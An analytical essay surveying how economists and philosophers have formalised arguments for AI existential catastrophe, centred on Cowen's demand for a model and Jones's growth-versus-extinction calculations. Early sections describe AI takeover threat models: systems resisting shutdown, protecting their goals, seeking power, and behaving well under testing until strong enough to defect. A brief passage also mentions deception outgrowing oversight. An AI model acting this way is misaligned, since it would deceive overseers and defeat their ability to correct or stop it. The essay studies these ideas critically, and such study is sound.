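# How arguments for AI catastrophe have fared among economists and analytic philosophers

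## The argument, its two new audiences and the demand for a model

The argument for AI catastrophe is a chain of reasoning from the prospect of very capable artificial intelligence to the conclusion that it could kill everyone or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Computer scientists, futurists and a few philosophers worked the argument out between about 2000 and 2014, mostly for one another and mostly in online essays, conference volumes and one widely read book. Since about 2020, economists and analytic philosophers have restated it as growth models, decision models, numbered premises and theorems. These translations are meant to keep the argument's content but put it in a form that each discipline accepts as an argument, so that its members can test it by their usual standards.

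### The argument as first stated

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version of the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He considered a system that picks its actions by how well they serve a harmless goal, winning at chess. The system can't win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it win more games, so it has a reason to acquire more. It would play less chess if someone changed its goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Nobody needs to program them in, because they follow from having a goal and being good at planning.

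Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long chapter on the same danger that year. He thought people went wrong by picturing an AI as a clever human with human restraint. An AI could be indifferent to people and still use the atoms in their bodies for something else. He also retold a story, probably apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did perfectly on the test photographs but failed in the field, because the photographs with tanks happened to show cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. In the same way, the makers of an AI could believe they had given it the goal they wanted and learn otherwise only after it had become powerful.

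The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard vocabulary in a 2012 paper and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could want nothing but paperclips. His instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some means serve almost any final goal, including survival, keeping one's present goals, getting smarter, better technology and more resources. Bostrom also argued that testing might not reveal a dangerous system. While a system is weaker than its makers, it does best by behaving well, whatever it wants, because good behaviour keeps it running. A dangerous system that was waiting until it was stronger would therefore behave the same way as a safe one.

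The argument goes roughly as follows. Nothing known about brains makes human intelligence a ceiling, so people may one day build a superintelligence, a system far better than they are at nearly every mental task. Its goals might differ from ours. Whatever they are, power over the world would probably help it achieve them, and people stand in the way of that power. Alignment, which means giving the system the goals its makers intend, is hard, and the makers may have only one try.

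The prose is persuasive, but it passes over some gaps in the argument. Orthogonality is a thesis about which minds are possible, and by itself it gives no reason to expect that the minds people build will have bad goals. Instrumental convergence shows that power would be useful to a system, but not that a real system would try to get it or would succeed against people and other machines. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed all of this, but readers had to search for how likely the conclusion was and which claim to dispute.

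### What economists and philosophers accept as an argument

Economists usually make an argument about the future by building a model. The modeller writes the assumptions as equations and includes agents who want something, face limits and respond to incentives. The parameter values come from data, or at least from a range that data make plausible. The conclusion follows by calculation, and a critic can challenge it by changing an assumption and checking whether the result still holds.

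An economist who hears the paperclip story therefore still has to ask who paid for the machine, and why its owner, an insurer or a rival firm with its own machine does not pay to stop it. The economist also has to ask how quickly the returns to extra intelligence fall when factories, ore and electricity stay scarce, because the claim that the machine "would be much cleverer than us" does not include a parameter to work with.

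Analytic philosophers want a valid argument, one in which the conclusion cannot be false if all the premises are true. They number the premises so that an opponent has to say which one to deny. A toy version shows the form:

1. People will build AI systems that far surpass them at planning and acting.
2. Some of those systems will have goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Any such system with unintended goals will take power from people.
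4. If an AI system takes power from people, humanity permanently loses its prospects.
5. So humanity will permanently lose its prospects.

Someone who thinks great intelligence brings moral insight might deny premise 2. Someone who trusts other AI systems to keep a rogue one in check denies premise 3, and someone who would regard the machines as worthy heirs denies premise 4. Setting out the premises also makes it easier to see when a word changes meaning between them. If "goals" means any odd habit left over from training in premise 2, but a single fixed aim that the system pursues for years in premise 3, the argument only looks valid.

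The two standards differ more than this suggests. Philosophers reject an argument that has a false premise, but they can be satisfied by one that contains no numbers. Economists often work with false assumptions, such as an economy with one good and one immortal household, provided that the simplification isolates a mechanism worth seeing.

### A few tools

Four pieces of equipment come up again and again in the translations.

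Economists model well-being with a utility function that flattens as consumption grows, because an extra hundred dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The usual formula is $u(c) = c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, or $\ln c$ when $\gamma = 1$, where $c$ is consumption. The risk aversion coefficient, $\gamma$, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. If a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them when $\gamma$ is 1, and a quarter as much when $\gamma$ is 2. When $\gamma$ exceeds 1, utility has a ceiling, so even limitless riches add only a finite amount of it, which matters a great deal when weighing riches against survival.

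Discounting reduces the weight of later welfare or money by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A million dollars a century from now counts for about $7,600 today at a discount rate of 5%, and about $370,000 at 1%. Part of the rate can reflect impatience, which gives welfare less weight just because it comes later. Another part reflects curved utility, since an extra dollar will do less for our descendants if they are richer than we are.

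The value of a statistical life is the sum implied by what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. US agencies use a figure of about that size. Because it is based on small risks, it is not a price at which people would accept certain death.

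A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Philosophers can use credences to put numbers on a chain of premises. If someone gives each of five premises a credence of 0.8, in each case supposing the earlier ones true, their credence in all five together should be about 0.33. A person can therefore be fairly confident of every step and still have to consider the conclusion more likely false than true.

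### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

Translating the argument became an explicit aim in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Tyler Cowen, a sceptic, did the most to make it one. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and co-writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023), a March essay that a news site later reprinted, called AI a truly transformational technology and declined to argue about extinction on the worriers' terms. Cowen wrote that nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw what they would bring, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring either. Cowen therefore held that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" and rated every specific scenario as pretty unlikely.

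Cowen also tried to explain how people argue themselves into alarm. He thought it easier to describe how a society falls apart than how it holds together, so the longer someone reasons from a blank slate, the gloomier they get. He objected partly to the form of the arguments, mocking the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories" from LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky and others had developed much of their case. He did not oppose safety research, and had funded some alignment work through his own grant programme.

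Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to the LessWrong community, answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander looked for a better underlying argument and came up with three candidates.

Cowen might be relying on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, none has killed everyone. Alexander replied that about a dozen times a more intelligent human species has arisen from an older one, and the older one has disappeared each time, a base rate of about 100%. Cowen's essay didn't explain why the inventions were the better comparison. Or Cowen might be treating extinction as unlikely because it is only one of very many scenarios. Alexander responded by imagining a hundred-mile alien starship on its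 way to Earth. Anyone can list dozens of things the aliens might want, but the length of the list has no bearing on whether they will kill us. Finally, Cowen might be following a rule that unproven dangers count as zero. Alexander compared this to doctors saying early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus passing between people.

Alexander put his own credence in catastrophe at 33% and wanted a number from Cowen, since "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%. This reply to the step from "unpredictable" to "unlikely" seems to me to be hard to reject and to require no special assumption about AI.

 

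That point holds for any technology. Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is weaker. He wrote that a claim about which we know nothing should get 50%. But three rival claims cannot each get 50%, so the rule depends on how one divides the possibilities, which is the fault he had just found with counting scenarios. Cowen also made the practical argument that the long calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so staying as we are is not an option. Alexander replied mostly with a joke about America's talent for strangling innovation.

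### The demand for a model

In April Cowen changed his request and asked for the leading attempt at a canonical, refereed paper with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" showing that the risk was fairly high. He put the question to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and to people who ought to know, one of whom answered "zero". He reasoned that if the chance of catastrophe were even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics.

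He repeated the demand in May on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description, which Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom and empower the state. Joe Brenton, a forum user, transcribed the central passage in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* (2023). Cowen said that for COVID or climate change there are models people can examine, like or dislike, and test against data, but that after some 20 years of serious discussion of AI and extinction, "there isn't a single model done". He invited the worriers to join "the discourse of science".

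Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wondered whether Cowen had heard of the existing models. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when someone could afford the computing power needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Tom Davidson had modelled how fast AI would go from automating a fifth of mental work to all of it. David Roodman had fitted a curve to thousands of years of world output and found that it went to infinity within decades. Robin Hanson had written growth models with machine workers years before.

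Another participant pointed out that the listed models predict growth, and that none of them ends with the AI killing anyone. Kokotajlo answered that they do predict a world transformed by superintelligent machines, and asked whether Cowen accepted even that. For the killing, he cited simple game theory, in which an agent that maximises its expected utility will kill people if it has mature technology and the wrong utility function. He also cited the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument.

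I think the objection stands, though Kokotajlo's question was a fair one.

In the game-theoretic models, catastrophe follows from the assumption that an AI has the wrong utility function, and Cowen doubted that assumption. Growth models have no variable for human survival.

Philosophers had more to work with than economists. David Chalmers had asked that spring for the argument as explicit premises and a conclusion, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote him a version. In the thread where Kokotajlo gave his list, someone asked whether anything similar existed for economists. Those who replied offered little beyond a model of when to spend money on safety research.

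### Attempts and refusals

Brenton attached a bet to the challenge. He opened a question on Manifold, a prediction market, that would resolve to YES only if Cowen publicly acknowledged by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an actual mathematical model of the risk. The outcome therefore depended more on Cowen's opinion than on the state of research.

One entrant built a small simulation in which alignment rises, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception outgrows people's capacity to oversee it. The builder sent it to Cowen and reported that they both considered it "cool, but not actual evidence". That seems right, because the collapse follows from the curves the builder chose.

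A more useful proposal in the same discussion concerned the shape of such curves. In the video game *Factorio*, miners dig ore that is used to build more miners, so their number grows exponentially until they cover the map. A program built around an optimising compiler can also improve itself repeatedly, but nobody expects it to take over anything. The two cases differ in how much improvement each round of investment produces. The commenter offered $300 for an explicit model that drew on the record of chip factories and on the measured returns to larger AI systems. As a sanity check, the model would need more work if it implied that an AI should have taken over in 1982.

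The most developed candidate was *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. The team turned Carlsmith's premises into interactive software in which users enter their own credences and see what follows. Their precedent was a decades-long dispute among environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. A shared model focused the dispute on particular assumptions, and 20 of 22 organisations then agreed on a plan.

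Brenton suggested that this model might settle his market. In an exchange collected on the Alignment Forum under *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Samuel Dylan Martin argued that it plausibly was a model of how the world ends, since it sets out causal steps, each conditional on the one before. But its inputs are people's opinions. An economist's model has to derive the behaviour of firms, governments and machines from their objectives and capabilities, whereas a tree of credences takes that behaviour as given. Oil platforms are also an easier case, because the parties in Santa Barbara disagreed about objectives and costs but nobody doubted that the platforms existed.

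Others thought Cowen had asked for the wrong thing. One reader, commenting on Brenton's post, imagined someone ten million years ago asking for a mathematical model, testable against data, of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. No trend line pointed to the danger, and the true account would have sounded like a speculative story about animals inventing weapons. The analogy is a good answer to Cowen's inference that the lack of a model means there is probably no great risk, but it doesn't help anyone tell true speculative stories from false ones.

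Brenton posted the same challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a sceptic of AI risk research rejected modelling from the other side of the debate. The sceptic argued that so much was unknown about the technology and about what a future AI would want that any mathematics would be "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture, and Cowen had appealed to his readers' "inner Hayekian" in March. That appeal is in tension with his demand for a model, because if nobody can foresee the effects of radical technology, it is hard to see what a model of them could be calibrated to.

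Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, conceded that alignment researchers had done too little to set out their arguments in formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would clarify much. In his own paper, he aimed to establish power-seeking AI as a credible scientific hypothesis. He expected that most people who found it credible would want it investigated, whether they put the danger at 10% or 90%.

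Cowen had allies on LessWrong as well. *Where's the foom?* (2023), a post whose title uses the forum's slang for sudden runaway self-improvement, reports that its writer had already looked for a proper risk assessment and not found one. Physicists had produced such assessments at Los Alamos in the 1940s, on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and later on whether particle colliders could make black holes or other exotic dangers. A commenter replied that those studies relied on physics, and that there is no comparable general science of intelligence. The writer answered that the Los Alamos physicists had calculated one core step without a theory of everything the bomb would do to society, and that someone should be able to do the same for AI.

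One participant thought orthogonality was a poor candidate for mathematical treatment because it is a philosophical claim that nobody can really prove, although most people would accept it in the form "being smart does not make you automatically good". The participant found instrumental convergence more promising, but doubted that anyone could work out what fraction of all possible goals pursuing power would help achieve.

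### What Cowen has asked for since

In September, the political commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen had been challenging people worried about AI risk to make predictions one could invest on. Like the demand for a model, this would force a worried person to commit to something checkable. Yglesias saw a problem with the challenge, because the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly bullish, along the lines of "buy Nvidia", and had paid off well. A person can expect AI to make chip companies rich for years and then kill everyone, but no one could profit from the second prediction. A few days later, in *Wednesday assorted links* (2026), Cowen passed on a remark that interest rates on bonds would soar if investors really expected either huge gains or catastrophe. Few people would lend at 5% if the alternatives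 were a stock boom and never being repaid.

The call for precision has also come from outside economics. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) asked for the risk in the form that risk analysts use, $R = H \times E \times V$, where $H$ is the probability of a hazard, $E$ is the value exposed to it and $V$ is how vulnerable that value is. He found the exposure clear enough, since it is every human life from some date onwards. He found the hazard unclear, because "AI" is too vague a word to be assigned a probability and he could not tell which outcomes counted as "similarly bad" to extinction.

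Cowen's views on policy have hardly changed. In his March 2026 Free Press column, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", he argued that America's enemies will not slow down even if its government does. He expects large economic changes but modest growth. He joined Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and hundreds of others in signing a statement that, as Ryan Bourne summarised it on a Cato Institute podcast, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and bring vast wealth along with large-scale job losses. Yet in a keynote posted under the title *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he said AI would raise annual growth only from 2% to about 2.5%, because human bottlenecks hold the technology back. That increase would shorten the time an economy takes to double from 35 years to 28.

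A growth forecast does not settle whether humanity would survive, and neither did the growth models Kokotajlo offered in 2023. But a forecast does bear on the argument's first step, that greater intelligence brings vastly greater power. Cowen argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the more perspectives one adds to the economist's, such as those of anthropologists and sociologists, the harder it is to find any single factor, including intelligence, that would produce "breakaway economic growth". Patel objected that Cowen had first blamed slow growth on sectors like restaurants, which better minds would not speed up, and then on a shortage of the best people, which better minds would relieve. Cowen also rejected the growth models of the Stanford economist Charles Jones because he thought they relied too heavily on one factor.

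## Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction risk

In May 2023, Cowen complained on EconTalk that nobody had produced a model. That same month, Jones presented one that included human extinction, in a lecture to Markus' Academy, an online series that the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier hosts. Jones set out the full derivation that November in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and the journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published a revised version as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

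Jones supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year if all went well but might instead kill everyone, and asks how large a chance of extinction is worth taking. He calls this the Oppenheimer question in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of lecture slides. He assumes a chance of catastrophe rather than estimating one, and calculates how much risk a planner who wants to maximise total expected well-being would accept on everyone's behalf.

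### When to switch the AI off

In the first of Jones's two models, the planner chooses how many years, $T$, to run the AI. Consumption per person rises from $c_0$ to $c = c_0e^{gT}$, where $g$ is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, where $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. People consume $c$ every year from then on if they survive, and utility is zero if they don't.

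With $N$ people and a discount rate of $\rho$, expected welfare is

$$e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u(c_0e^{gT}).$$

The planner keeps the AI running for as long as one more year does more good than harm. That year brings a chance $\delta$ of losing $u(c)$, which is everything life is worth. It also raises consumption by a fraction $g$, a gain of $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the utility of one extra dollar. The factor $N/\rho$ multiplies both sides and cancels, so neither the size of the population nor the planner's patience affects the answer. Setting the loss equal to the gain and rearranging gives the stopping rule:

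$$v(c)\equiv\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old American has 40 years left to live and that life is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. An AI that brings 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk of extinction has a $g/\delta$ of 10. The planner should therefore run it until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

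A year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. The risk aversion coefficient, $\gamma$, determines how quickly this happens. Jones adds a constant to the usual utility formula:

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

with $\ln c$ in place of the fraction when $\gamma=1$. Without the constant, utility would be negative whenever $\gamma$ is above 1, and the planner would prefer extinction to life. Jones picks $\bar u$ so that $v$ equals 6 at today's consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1, that makes $\bar u$ equal to 6 for $\gamma=1$ and 7 for $\gamma=2$.

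### Forty years or four and a half

With $g=10\%$, $\delta=1\%$ and log utility ($\gamma=1$), $v$ is $6+\ln c$, so it reaches 10 only when $\ln c$ has risen by 4, or consumption has risen about 55-fold. American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is $1-e^{-0.4}$, or 33%. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone to raise expected welfare from 6 to about 6.7.

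With $\gamma=2$, $v$ is $7c-1$ and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner switches the AI off after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk. With $\gamma=3$, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a risk of about 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, $g/\delta$ falls to 5. A year of American life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on for any of these values of $\gamma$. With log utility, the planner therefore runs the AI for 40 years at the lower risk but never at 2%. Jones writes that the two risk figures are "completely made up", and nobody knows the true risk well enough to say which is closer.

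Oddly, the stopping rule also implies that, with log utility, the planner accepts more total risk when the AI is safer. Total exposure $\delta T$ is $1-6\delta/g$, which rises as the yearly risk $\delta$ falls. If engineers cut that risk from 1% to 0.1%, the planner runs the AI for 940 years, multiplies consumption by a 41-digit number, and accepts a 61% chance of extinction. With $\gamma=2$, the same improvement lowers the total risk from 4% to under 3%. The increase in risk under log utility is a good reason to distrust that version of the model, even apart from the size of its first answer.

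The choice depends on people's incomes as well as their attitudes to risk. With $\gamma=2$, someone who consumes half the American average has a $v$ of 2.5 and would accept even the more dangerous AI, while someone who consumes twice the average has a $v$ of 13 and would refuse even the safer one. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggested that poor countries might be more willing to take the gamble than rich ones, and that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate far more risk than the average person.

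The formula is less plausible for poor countries, though, because at $\gamma=2$ it gives life a negative value for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year. A great many people live on less than that and clearly want to live. The formula may work well enough for Americans getting richer, but it can't show what the world's poor would risk.

### Why infinite riches buy so little

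In the second model Jones avoids having to choose a yearly risk. The planner now faces a single decision, to adopt AI for good or to do without it, and adoption carries a one-time risk $\delta$ that everyone dies immediately. If $U_0$ is welfare without AI and $U_{AI}$ is welfare with it, provided people survive, the planner should adopt it when $(1-\delta)U_{AI}$ is greater than $U_0$. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

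$$\delta^*=1-\frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}.$$

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption becomes infinite at once, the extreme case that economists call a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average. The working paper gives these cutoffs:

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
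|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The third column of cutoffs implies that a planner with $\gamma=2$ would turn down infinite wealth for everybody if it came with a 10% chance of extinction, because utility has a ceiling. That ceiling is $\bar u = 7$, and an average American is already at 6. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the planner would accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, about 14%, in exchange for infinite wealth. But when future years are discounted and added up, ordinary growth of 2% delivers half of that gain anyway, which lowers the cutoff to 7.1%. An AI that brings 10% growth gets most of the way to the ceiling without a singularity, so its cutoff is not much lower than 7.1%.

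When $\gamma$ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound. Infinite consumption then gives infinite utility, so any risk of extinction short of certainty is worth taking to get it. Jones calls this result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

The cutoffs also depend on how much growth AI brings. Cowen expects growth of about 2.5%. With that rate, $\gamma=2$ and no change in mortality, the second model gives a cutoff of about 0.9%. An economist who expects little from AI should therefore tolerate very little risk from it. Jones adds that AI seems most likely to be capable of killing everyone in the same futures where it is capable enough to transform living standards.

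### Longer lives as payment for risk

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29.0% when $\gamma=2$, far more than infinite consumption does, because the ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones says these years are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, and the published summary of his lecture to Markus' Academy describes the choice as weighing lives against lives rather than against consumption.

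Most of the 29% comes from the longer lives that AI could bring. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and another 1% of people die each year, so the weight on each later year falls by 2%. A steady stream of one unit of well-being a year is then worth $1/0.02$, or 50. If AI halves the death rate, the weight falls by only 1.5% a year and the same stream is worth about 66.7. A 25% chance of extinction reduces that expected value to 50, so a planner who expected no extra wealth from AI would still accept a risk of up to 25%, for any value of $\gamma$. The gain in consumption accounts for the remaining few percentage points.

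The calculation favors AI by assuming that, without it, the death rate stays at 1% forever, with no new cures for cancer or heart disease. If ordinary medicine would eventually bring some of the same gains, the benefit of AI for those gains is only that they arrive sooner, and the acceptable risk is lower.

Bostrom (2026) makes a similar argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone now alive will eventually die of something. On that view, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Jones's planner also counts later generations, and one might expect this to make a large difference.

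### The surprise at low discount rates

When lives do not get longer, a planner who gives more weight to the distant future is more careful about extinction, as one would expect. Jones lowered the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, while still assuming a singularity. With $\gamma=2$ and no change in the death rate, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the overall rate at which future years lose weight approaches zero, the cutoff does too, because the planner is risking an endless future for a finite gain.

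But when AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from about 30% to 91%. Without AI, the weight on future years now falls by 0.55% a year, so a steady stream is worth about 182 times its annual value. With AI, the weight falls by 0.05% a year and the stream is worth 2,000 times its annual value. Losing 91% of 2,000 leaves about 182, so the planner breaks even.

The exact figure of 91% means little, since choosing −0.40% would have given about 83% and −0.49% would have given 98%. The result also depends on an assumption about births. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die the population grows faster for ever, and a patient planner puts enormous weight on the extra people. He offers a second example to show that the effect doesn't depend on this assumption. If a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, the planner accepts a risk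 of up to 50%. This supports the general point that patience can make longer lives worth a large gamble, though the accepted risk is much lower than 91%.

Jones revised these results before publication. In his 2025 slides summarising the journal article, he still gave 33% for log utility, but "2% or less" for a $\gamma$ of 2 or 3. For $\gamma=3$ he gave 25% if AI halves mortality, and he added that this holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The 4.9%, 29.0% and 91% are therefore the working paper's figures, not the published ones. Greater curvature still lowers the acceptable risk and longer lives still raise it, but the working paper's startling result for patient planners no longer holds.

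The revised model has two discount rates, one for how people weigh their own later years and one for how the planner weighs later generations. Suppose that people discount their own future by 1% a year and AI cuts their yearly chance of death from 1% to 0.5%. Each life is then worth 66.7 instead of 50, so the highest extinction risk worth accepting is again 25%. The weight on later generations doesn't affect this result, because every generation's lives improve in the same proportion and the weight cancels out.

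### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

The first model's comparison is also unfair, because the economy stops growing once the planner switches the AI off. One extension, posted on an online forum, spreads the risk over time and lets consumption grow by 2% a year when the AI is not running. With $\gamma=1.01$, 10% AI growth and a 1% yearly risk, the planner runs the AI for 37 years under the original assumptions. With the 2% growth and a 5% discount rate, this drops to 15 years. If the discount rate is 1% instead, the planner never switches the AI on.

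The algebra for log utility shows why. If $g_0$ is ordinary growth, the planner now stops when

$$v(c)=\frac{g-g_0}{\delta}-\frac{g_0}{\rho}.$$

Only the growth that AI adds counts in its favor, which lowers the first term from 10 to 8. The second term appears because extinction would also destroy future ordinary growth, and a patient planner gives that loss more weight. At a 1% discount rate, the right-hand side is exactly 6, the value of a year of American life today. Patience made no difference in Jones's first model, but here it determines whether the planner should begin at all. Even with log utility, which produced the alarming 33%, abstaining can be the better choice.

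The same extension also models a pause for safety research, which Jones had noted was missing from his own analysis. In one exercise, AI brings 30% growth, and a six-month pause lowers its yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only when utility is weakly curved and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the larger amount. In the best case, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. When the pause is not worthwhile, it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

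In another exercise, the planner could choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, waiting five years would cut the risk from 1% to 0.6%, and waiting thirteen years would cut it to 0.27%. The original results suggested that many planners should not wait at all, especially those with strongly curved utility and little patience. A correction in August 2025 withdrew part of this result. The original code had stopped at a local optimum, an answer better than those near it but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pauses were worthwhile in cases where the original table had given a pause of zero.

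The mistake is easy to make because a short pause can lose more through delayed growth than it gains through lower risk, while a pause of many years gains more than it loses. A program that starts at zero and tries small changes will therefore stop at zero. The correction weakens the case against pausing, but the exercise still assumes that risk falls just because time passes. A real pause would lower risk only if people used it to make AI safer.

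Jones's second model assumes that there is no extinction risk without AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to this kind of assumption in the wider literature. They argue that if dangerous technologies already exist, halting development is dangerous too, and faster development can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for safety.

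### A cutoff a hundred times lower

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask nearly the same question as Jones, using nearly the same kind of model, but get very different numbers. They consider a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and an AI that raises growth to 30%. The highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 0.28% in their table, although their text misprints it as 0.0028%. It falls to about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2 and rises to 45% with log utility.

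The gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes mostly from how the two models value life, and has little to do with AI. Jones chose the constant in his utility function so that a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, the figure that Americans' choices about safety imply. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which is the ratio one gets by entering a typical income in dollars. A year of life is then worth roughly 430 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 47,000 years at 2.

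Using Jones's value of six in their scenario, with everything else unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. Multiplying the value of life by seventy, or by several thousand, needs a separate argument, though someone might reasonably hold that extinction matters more than people's spending on airbags and smoke alarms suggests. Growiec and Prettner warn that this use of the utility formula is "uncharted territory". They also show that the result depends heavily on when the catastrophe comes. The same planner who would refuse a 1% chance of dying now would accept certain extinction, in exchange for the growth, if it came at least 196 years after AI takes over.

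In both models, the answer depends on whether risk aversion is above or below 1. Most of the estimates that Growiec and Prettner cite are above 1. Jones's planner acts for everybody and has no rivals, but Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the real decision. They worry that these people may have unusually little fear of existential risk or may feel that competition leaves them no choice.

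### A tenth of humanity, or a tenth of a chance

Jones's planner is indifferent between an event that kills 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Both give each person a 10% chance of death, and the planner sums over individuals. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

The feeling has a good basis. In the model, a population that loses a tenth of its members never makes up the loss, because it keeps growing at the same fixed rate from a smaller base. In reality, survivors can have more children and rebuild, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. Growiec and Prettner (2025) make this difference precise in separate work on extinction and impatience. People can partly or even fully hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against human extinction. That is a serious problem for the largest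 cutoffs in Jones's table, because they come from trading a risk of extinction against ordinary deaths one for one.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) tried to make the model more cautious about population. The first change let AI affect population growth as a whole, since a technology that doubles lifespans could surely affect birth rates too. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2%, the acceptable risk rises from 30% in the original model to 52%, and fast enough growth would justify any level of risk. harsimony then made each additional person count for less as the population gets larger, just as an extra dollar is worth less to someone rich. A logarithmic version of this change lowered the acceptable risk to 36%, and a more sharply curved version lowered it to 8%.

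The 36% rests on a questionable step. To simplify the algebra, harsimony set the starting population to 1, on the ground that shifting a utility function up or down changes nothing. This is true for most choices but not for a gamble on extinction, where the planner compares life with a fixed zero. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive today drop out of the sum and only growth in their numbers counts. If the sum used the logarithm of eight billion instead, faster population growth would add relatively little to it, and the planner would risk much less for that growth. In the same post, harsimony raises a separate worry that applies to all these models, including Jones's. A society that accepts a large risk each time a new technology seems to justify it will probably not last long. After four gambles, each with a 25% risk of extinction, its chance of having survived is 32%.

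### Risk without a mechanism

Jones's model is not the one Cowen had asked for, because it doesn't show that the risk is high. The modeller chooses the level of risk, $\delta$. No AI in the model has a goal, seeks power or deceives anyone, and the results would be the same if the danger came from an engineered virus or a particle collider. A critic who thinks that AI will never escape human control can set $\delta$ to zero without contradicting anything in the mathematics.

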